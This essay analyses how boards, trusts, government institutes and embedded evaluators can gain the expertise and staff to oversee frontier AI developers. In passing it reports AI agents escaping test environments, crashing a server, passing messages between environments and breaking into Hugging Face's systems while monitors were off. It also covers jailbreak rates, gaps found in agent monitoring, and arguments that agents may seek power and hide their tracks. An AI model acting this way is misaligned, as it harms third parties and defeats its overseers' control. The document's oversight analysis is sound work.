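Written dissents and private questions help overseers who can't assess a test themselves. A more direct remedy is to add a technical expert who can, either as a fellow member or as an employee. A member has a vote and hears the managers' answers directly, but usually has another full-time job. An employee has no vote but can spend weeks on the evidence between meetings.

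### What an expert member adds

A member who has run evaluations can notice that a report leaves out an important result, such as the model's scores with more computing power, and ask for it. An outside adviser could suggest the same question, but a member usually has a right to see the confidential papers, can follow up on evasive answers, and can vote against the release if nobody produces the data. A technically experienced member can also help the others judge candidates for technical posts.

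### The case against a designated expert

Gesser, Juergens and Regner, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, are sceptical about appointing AI specialists to boards. *Board Oversight of AI*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in April 2026, advises companies in general, most of which use AI rather than build it. The partners point out that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the other qualities a public company's director needs. Those who do have often worked in the technology industry, so they may own stakes in AI companies or have commercial ties to suppliers. Appointing an AI specialist may also raise the question of why the board has no specialist in cybersecurity or political risk.

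The lawyers also worry that other directors may defer too much to the expert, so that the board argues less and becomes worse at assessing management's plans independently. Over time, they think, the other directors may also see less reason to learn about AI.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safety report contains a serious mistake. An expert who studies the evidence has a 60% chance of spotting it and a generalist has a 20% chance, and each member's chance is independent of the others'. A committee of four would then catch the mistake this often:

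| Committee of four | Everyone studies the evidence | Only the experts study it |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 59% | 0% |
| One expert | 80% | 60% |
| Two experts | 90% | 84% |

A committee of four generalists who all do the reading catches the mistake 59% of the time. If an expert replaces one of them and the other three leave the reading to her, the committee catches it 60% of the time, so appointing her achieves almost nothing. A second expert helps a lot, even if the generalists stop reading, provided the two experts tend to miss different mistakes. If they trained in the same methods and always miss the same mistakes, the rate stays at 60%.

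Gesser and colleagues don't think these problems should deter a company that has found a suitable person. They respond to the worry about learning by saying that every director should have at least a basic understanding of AI, maintained through training and regular reports. A chair can also discourage deference by asking the other members to write down their views before the expert speaks, which gives them a reason to read the papers.

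The lawyers suggest that boards rely on managers and outside specialists, as Delaware law allows, instead of on an expert director. This is sensible advice for a retailer whose board wants to know how the company uses AI to forecast demand. It works less well for a frontier developer's board, because that board has to check the managers' account.

The lawyers say that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert director at only a very small percentage of companies. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, belong in that group if any do, so the lawyers' point also supports requiring an expert director at both.

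### The record of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made Kolter its chair that September, when Altman left it. For a long time, the public did not know whether the committee had ever used its powers. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask the company to delay a release until certain precautions had been taken. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025).

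Kolter answered that question on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice, and that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not resisted.

The requests for data show the value of expertise better than the two formal delays do. To request data, the committee had to notice that its evidence was incomplete, which is easier when the chair knows what complete evidence looks like.

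Kolter's testimony also bears on the argument that formal power adds little to safety, which rests partly on the premise that overseers who can't test a developer's account will follow the developer's recommendation. OpenAI's committee evidently doesn't always follow the company's recommendations, but Kolter, its chair, can test much of what the staff tell him. His testimony therefore supports having expert members, but it doesn't show that a committee of generalists would have asked for the same data.

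It also doesn't show how much the delays improved safety. The public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the extra data changed a decision. A delay could be anything from a two-day wait for a missing table to a month spent rebuilding a safeguard. The number of releases the committee reviewed isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell how often it intervenes. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

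In O'Brien's article, Kolter said the committee's concerns include agents that leak data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights, biological weapons, cyber attacks and harm to users' mental health. No machine-learning professor is an expert on all of these. Kolter also said that very few people, even those deep in the field, had anticipated the abilities and risks that models now have. So an expert member's sense of what the next model can do may also be out of date.

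The committee needs expertise most when there is no written standard to apply. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated a forthcoming model, Astra, as having Critical cyber capabilities. The company's Preparedness Framework set out no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached it. According to Not For Private Gain, the company was improvising its precautions, which included isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and extra monitoring. A generalist can check precautions against a list of requirements, but when no such list exists, it takes expertise to judge whether the precautions would stop this particular model.

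### Paul Christiano's appointment

The restructuring agreements gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to find a second director, besides the committee's chair, who would not sit on the company's board. It appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreements, suggests that the appointment was a public-relations move after the attack on Hugging Face. But even if the appointment was partly for show, it could improve the committee's decisions.

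The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano has given some reason to expect that he will do so. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

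In his statement, Christiano also makes the technical argument that developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, which could in theory lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks. He thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility. If OpenAI's staff tell him they found no sign of such behaviour in a new model, he will probably want to know how they looked for it and whether the model could have hidden it.

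The same beliefs might make him too quick to see danger in an ambiguous result, which is another reason for the committee's generalists to keep reading the evidence.

Christiano works for the government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. He has recused himself there from matters involving OpenAI, which is a normal way to handle a conflict of interest. But he has also recused himself from all model evaluations, so he can't help the government test models from Anthropic or Google either. The foundation didn't explain in its announcement why the recusal is so broad. Presumably an OpenAI director shouldn't judge his company's competitors or learn their secrets.

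OpenAI's committee thus gained an experienced evaluator, and CAISI lost his help with evaluations. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and has now served Anthropic's trust, CAISI and OpenAI's committee. His career suggests that few people have his background, which would make it harder for the foundation to find one without a government post and for CAISI to replace him. One career can't show exactly how few such people there are, but overseers appear to be drawing on the same small group.

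When an expert moves from one overseer to another, the overseer they leave is weakened. Strengthening both requires training more experts, and staff jobs on oversight committees would be one way to train them. An analyst who spent three years checking a developer's evaluations would be a much better candidate for a committee seat than most people are now.

### Staff for a part-time committee

Even a committee made up entirely of experts would have little time. If five members each gave two days a month, they would work a total of 120 days a year, just over half of one full-time job. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Hayden Field's courtroom live blog, as copied on techyes. At 220 working days each, they work 44,000 days a year.

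A staff of five would raise the committee's total to about 1,200 days, still less than 3% of the company's. The staff could check samples of the company's work, though they couldn't repeat it all. Suppose 50 evaluations support a release and ten of them have a serious fault. If the staff rechecked five at random, they would have a 69% chance of picking at least one faulty evaluation. Because the company couldn't predict which five they would choose, it would have a reason to do all 50 properly.

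In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had announced its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they worked mainly on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive. The foundation may have made unannounced appointments, but remarks by its chair, Bret Taylor, suggest that it has other priorities. When a lawyer in the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

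In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer told the jury that the foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and that their primary work had become grant-making, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He was complaining that the foundation didn't do AI research. To oversee the company, the foundation needs people who can check the company's research, even if it does none of its own.

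The foundation seems to have a right of access to such people. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists access to the company's employees among the conditions, and the company must provide it under a contract called the Support and Services Agreement. But the contract is not public, and little is known about what the company has provided under it. Not For Private Gain rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant".

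The foundation can also afford to hire analysts. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and in March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Five analysts at $1 million each would cost 0.5% of that $1 billion.

The committee could borrow analysts from the company under the agreement, and they would already know its systems. However, a borrowed analyst would eventually go back to work for the people whose tests she had criticised. Analysts hired by the foundation itself would be more independent but would need time to learn how OpenAI works.

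For now, the committee's evidence comes mostly from teams that management can reorganise. One of the groups Kolter described in court in May was the preparedness team, which handles OpenAI's safety framework. The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A committee with its own staff would know which account was right and could find out who now does the team's work.

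Management can also dismiss the people who know most. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

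Their letter gives one side of a dispute. They write that they acted in good faith and within the company's norms, which they think have since shifted. But if they are right about the fear, the committee is less likely to hear doubts that staff haven't put in a report. Analysts paid by the foundation could voice their own doubts without risking a job at the company, though they too would learn less if employees stopped talking to them.

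The committee has since gained another source of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let people from the nonprofit research lab Transluce spend six weeks on its premises reviewing some of its tests for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI over access, so the committee will have to settle any technical disputes about what an assessor needs to see. The assessors will leave after six weeks, and someone will then have to check whether OpenAI fixes the problems they found.

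### What the committee could have checked before the Hugging Face attack

The public doesn't know what OpenAI told the committee before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as the earlier incidents came to light and what the committee did in response.

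The committee could have been useful at several points. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

If nobody told the committee about these events, a rule requiring the company to report any escape from a test environment within a day might have helped. The committee's members wouldn't have needed technical training to write it. But the rule might still have failed in June, because the responders would have had to recognise that they were seeing an escape.

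If the committee did know, it faced the harder question of whether the patch was enough to make the tests safe again. A generalist could have asked whether anyone had looked for other ways out, while an expert might have asked whether OpenAI was running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI has since acknowledged that these monitors did not run on the evaluations involved.

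A staff member with access to the company's systems could have found this out in June, without waiting for an incident, by comparing a list of current evaluations with a list of monitored ones. Part-time directors would have struggled to make that comparison in the three days between the crash and the restart, however much they knew about machine learning.

### Experts and staff for Anthropic's trust

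Anthropic's prospectus says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety. None of the four current trustees has made a career of research in that field, so the trust would fit this description better if a safety researcher took the empty seat. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Cuéllar joined. Without a machine-learning researcher of their own, they may rely on Anthropic's opinion of the candidates who would be checking its work. They could reduce this reliance by asking researchers at universities or other evaluation groups about the candidates.

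It is difficult to find out whether the trustees have staff. The trust doesn't have to make public filings about itself, as loops pointed out shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees have a right to request resources from the company, which could presumably include an analyst's salary.

An analyst might help the trust even more than another expert trustee would. The trustees receive a long technical Risk Report every few months, and an analyst could spend the time in between working out which of its claims they should question. The job may become more important if, as Mowshowitz expects, the trust runs Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. An analyst who started now could have years of experience by then.

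### Financial experts on audit committees

Oversight of frontier AI is too new to show whether expert members prevent disasters, but oversight of company accounts has a longer record. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies in the United States to disclose whether their audit committee, which oversees the accounts, had at least one financial expert. A company without one had to explain why.

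In a 2005 paper, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 companies that had restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. They found that restatements were much less likely if the board or audit committee included an independent director with financial expertise. An independent board or audit committee made no detectable difference by itself. Directors with no ties to managers apparently didn't help much unless one of them could read the accounts critically.

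The kind of expertise seems to matter too. American regulators first proposed to count mainly people with accounting experience as financial experts, but later widened the definition to include others, such as executives who had supervised accountants. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu studied how share prices responded to 702 appointments to audit committees before the Act took effect. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not respond when the person was another kind of financial expert.

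A share price reflects what investors expect of a director, not what she later achieves. Still, investors in this study apparently saw little value in the broader kind of expert, and a developer could stretch the term "AI expert" in the same way, to cover anyone who has run a software company.

Experts can also lack the standing to act on what they know. In a 2014 study, Patrick Badolato, Dain Donelson and Matthew Ege found less earnings manipulation at companies whose audit committees had both financial expertise and high status relative to the managers. They measured status by indicators such as seats on other boards. Sutskever had the same problem on OpenAI's former board. He understood the technology as well as anyone but worked for the chief executive.

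All these results are correlations, and well-run companies may find it easier to recruit experts. Accounting also has settled rules, and many mistakes are eventually discovered, whereas an expert on AI evaluations has fewer rules to apply and may never learn that she missed something.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act dealt with resources separately from expertise. It led to rules that let audit committees hire their own lawyers and other advisers, with the company paying whatever the committee considers appropriate. The New York Stock Exchange also requires listed companies to have internal auditors, who meet the audit committee without managers present. OpenAI's safety committee has less control over its resources, because the foundation's full board settles any dispute about what is reasonable, and most of that board's members also run the company.

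### Expert directors at banks before the 2008 crisis

Evidence from banks is mixed. In a 2009 paper, Harald Hau and Marcel Thum examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They reported that board members at state-owned banks had much less experience of finance and management than those at private banks. Banks whose boards knew less about finance also lost more in the financial crisis.

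This is weaker evidence for expert members than it looks, because state-owned banks differed from private ones in other ways too. Many had politicians on their boards and had long been able to borrow cheaply because the state guaranteed their debts. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of the boards' knowledge from the effects of other differences.

Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in a 2014 study that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others in good times and much worse during the crisis. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans. The results are consistent with directors understanding the risks and supporting them because shareholders stood to gain.

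The two results can both be right. Some German board members may have been unable to recognise a dangerous investment, whereas the American experts could recognise one and thought it worth making. Expertise helps directors pursue whatever goals they have, and a bank's directors are supposed to serve its shareholders, even though much of the damage from a banking crisis falls on other people.

An expert's other employer can influence her goals too. In 2008, Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate reported that companies raised more outside funding after commercial bankers joined their boards, but the extra money went mostly to firms with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Those firms are safe customers for a bank, even if borrowing more does little for their own shareholders.

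For an AI developer, this means that an expert director's instructions matter as much as her knowledge. OpenAI's safety committee must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors, according to its prospectus, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. An expert on Anthropic's board could understand a model's dangers and still vote to release it because she thought the returns justified the risk.

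## Government testers, secondees and embedded evaluators

Unlike company directors, government testers have no shareholders to satisfy, and they can run evaluations all year, which part-time trustees can't. But they have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, who pay more, and much of the evidence the testers need is inside the companies.

### Testing bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union

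Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Unlike the other two, the European Commission's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, which covers companies that offer the most capable models in Europe.

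| | AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | A small team inside the standards agency NIST | About 125 people, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) |
| Money | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | A €9 million tender for outside technical help on safety (2025) |
| Technical pay | About £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) | Most federal salaries stop at $195,200 (2025) | Standard EU scales, often on fixed-term contracts |
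| Time before release | Whatever the developer agrees to | Up to 30 days under a voluntary framework (2026) | No fixed period |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | A legal right, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Power over a release | None | None of its own | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

Britain's institute has far more money than CAISI. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power.

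None of these bodies can match industry pay. Anthropic has advertised safety research jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000 a year before shares, over 50% more than the top British salary in the table. Some testers probably accept lower pay because a government job lets them examine unreleased models from several rival companies, which no developer can offer.

The AI Office also gets technical assistance from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and works with the British institute too. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund it, though the companies have given it free use of their models. When several overseers learn from the same few specialists, their agreement is weaker evidence, because a blind spot in METR's methods could affect them all.

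### What testers can establish for themselves

| Question | What a government tester can find out | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Its scores on the tester's own evaluations | The right version of the model, with safeguards switched off |
| Do the safeguards work? | Whether the tester's own attacks get through | How often real users get through, and what the company's monitoring catches |
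| How did the company train it? | Very little | The training data, the computing power used, and whether the model has met similar tests |
| What has gone wrong inside the company? | Nothing, unless outsiders notice | Logs, incident reports and conversations with staff |

For the first two questions, a skilled tester with a good copy of the model can often do without the developer's account. In September 2025, OpenAI said that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biology safeguards, and that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. OpenAI had given the British team versions of its models that don't refuse requests and shown them the reasoning of its monitoring systems. The institute's later evaluation of GPT-5.5 covered safeguards as well as hacking ability, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models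 in UK cyber evaluation*.

Testers working from outside a company can't see its training or internal incidents. They could not have noticed in May 2026, for example, that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages between test environments. Britain and the United States have to ask for such information, whereas the AI Office can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, access to the model or its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the office still needs people who know which documents to ask for and can understand them.

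Developers can also have good reasons to change the terms of access. Anthropic resumed outside cyber testing after a series of incidents involving its Claude models and imposed security requirements on the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A dangerous model can escape through an evaluator's computers, so the requirements may be sensible. They also show that a tester without legal powers has to accept the developer's terms.

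### Britain's test of two OpenAI models

The British institute produced unusually strong evidence of its own in December 2026. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told OpenAI's models to break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

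In an earlier simulation, The Last Ones, models attacked a small, weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete all 32 steps in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted way in. A model therefore has to find a weakness that the builders didn't know about.

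| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% confidence level. The older model's failures suggest that the network wasn't trivially easy. An experienced tester would still want to know why some of GPT-6 Astra's runs did not finish. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and the tester would also want to know how much the models gained from that error. The simulation had no security team watching for intruders, so the result is an upper estimate of how well the model would do against a well-guarded company.

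Here the government chose, built and scored the test, so OpenAI could not pick an evaluation that suited it, unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, against its own commercial interest, so the test confirmed a claim that an overseer had little reason to doubt. The test may be more useful when the institute runs it on other developers' models, as it plans to. A company that reports much lower capability will then have to explain any strong score on Zero Energy.

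*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the testers worked with cyber safeguards disabled, so the test gives the institute little evidence about whether the public version of the model is safe. The figures on that question are OpenAI's own. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's monitoring might catch the attacker first, but only OpenAI has the data to show how often it does.

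The institute also had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take more than seven days one after another, so the testers must have run several at once. Four days also left little time to notice a setup error, fix it and start again. The public report appeared on 1 December, after the launch.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. A test that every new model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, so the institute will have to keep building harder tests. Its main expense is likely to be skilled people's time, since a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than $200.

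### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

American officials showed in June 2026 that a government can also overrule a developer without much evidence of its own. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order also required the agencies to design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment.

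Ten days later, before that framework existed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The controls removed the public's access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The models returned on 1 July.

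Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. If so, the officials relied on the technical judgement of a company with several interests in the outcome. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops competing models.

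Amazon's engineers may have been right about the jailbreak, but a jailbreak shows only that a safeguard failed on certain requests. Deciding whether the model should stay on sale also requires knowing how much the answers would help an attacker and whether rival models give the same answers. CAISI does this kind of testing and had worked with Anthropic's models since 2024. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked CAISI to check Amazon's report before the Commerce Department acted.

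The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had still not published it in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the framework covers. In June, OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it released the model more broadly in July after officials approved the wider release. An outsider can't tell whether officials based either decision on a test, a company's advice or politics.

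*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark could become the basis of a workable system of compulsory review. Officials with their own benchmark would depend less on whoever sent them a report. But a benchmark of cyber capability would not have settled the June dispute by itself, because that dispute was apparently about a safeguard.

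The episode complicates the argument that overseers without expertise defer to the developer. These overseers overruled the developer, but apparently by deferring to another company. Britain's institute, by contrast, has good evidence about OpenAI's models but no power to stop their release.

### Borrowing and recruiting staff

Governments can fill some gaps in expertise with secondees, specialists on fixed-term loan from other organisations. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Ordinary companies don't qualify, so CAISI can borrow a machine-learning professor this way but not an engineer who trains models at OpenAI.

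The U.S. Tech Force, which the administration announced in December 2025, aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists to work in government for two-year terms. Its main purpose is to modernise the government's technology, and its private partners include OpenAI and xAI. If it sent people to CAISI, they would know recent training methods, but some of them would hope to work for a partner company afterwards.

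The European Commission borrows national experts from member states' administrations, usually for up to four years, while their home employers keep paying them. No developer pays these experts, but few people in their home administrations have tested a frontier model. In Britain, Meta gave $1 million for fellowships that place AI specialists in government to build AI tools for public services. If a developer funded government testers in the same way, the testers would have a conflict of interest.

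A government could also send its own testers to work at a developer for a year. They would learn how the company chooses training data and decides when a model is ready, which outsiders seldom see, and would bring that knowledge back. They might also adopt the company's assumptions, or the company might offer them jobs.

Permanent recruitment has probably done more than secondment to build technical knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Christiano also worked at OpenAI before he joined the American institute, and he is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Staff also leave the institutes for developers, as Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025.

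Conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with money and former employers, and they can't remove a belief that somebody picked up in an earlier job. American criminal law bars federal employees, including people on loan from universities, from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. Ethics rules also normally bar new employees from matters involving a former employer for a year. Britain can make senior officials wait before they join a company, and usually bars them from lobbying the government for two years after they leave.

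### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI. The other four were compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators in September.

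Outside testers examine a finished or nearly finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about it and talk to employees. They could therefore learn about training and internal incidents, the two subjects outside testers know least about.

METR has tried both approaches at Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed a document Anthropic had written, reading drafts with and without the redactions. Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They did the work of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving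 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The access revealed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up research, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace of research. In the private version, the company's best guess was a factor slightly under two. It thought this was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

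The public statement was accurate, but a reader would probably have assumed a comfortable margin. The margin matters because a doubled rate of progress is one way to reach Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it questioned another of the company's conclusions, because it thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. METR used its own reasoning to reach both judgments, as an evaluator must to be an effective check on a developer.

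The evidence was still uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

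Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. The public has therefore replaced some of its reliance on Anthropic with reliance on METR. Anthropic's trustees don't have to rely on METR in this way, because they have a broad right to information and can ask for the full version.

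In the summer of 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks the needed independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

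Seven weeks later, METR published its disagreement over the early-warning threshold. That and its refusal of payment count somewhat against the charge of dependence. The complaint about staffing is fair, since two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. By October, six METR employees had equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But more staff don't solve the problem of authority, because under a voluntary arrangement the company can end the access of an evaluator it dislikes.

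Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who are both expert and independent. For instance, they should understand how evaluations go wrong and shouldn't hold shares in the company. But in September the company acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race.

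Evaluators could instead be public employees. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. A company could not dismiss them for an awkward finding. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would have to find the evaluators. Placing five at each of six companies would require 30 people who understood frontier training. That could be most of the staff CAISI's 2024 budget would pay for.

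### Three ways an overseer can become captured

Capture is an overseer's drift towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. A captured overseer tends to favour the company repeatedly, unlike one that defers once because it is short of time. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied this danger in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues reach the agenda, nine mentioned their management of information, and seven mentioned the industry's high status, which can make officials want to share its views.

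These interviews show what experts worry about in policymaking generally, more than in testing, and can't show how often companies succeed. But they help distinguish three routes to capture that need different remedies.

Capture by interest happens when an overseer stands to gain from pleasing the company, for example through a future job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The prospect of a job can also have the opposite effect. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms that defend companies had on average been tougher in their enforcement cases. A reputation for skill may have helped them more than one for leniency. For AI testers, waiting periods and bans on holding shares reduce the temptation to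 please companies but also make recruitment harder.

Overseers can also come to share a company's outlook even when they have nothing to gain. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision, and he found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. METR's social ties create a similar risk, which conflict-of-interest rules about owning shares don't address. Rotating evaluators between companies or including people from other fields might help.

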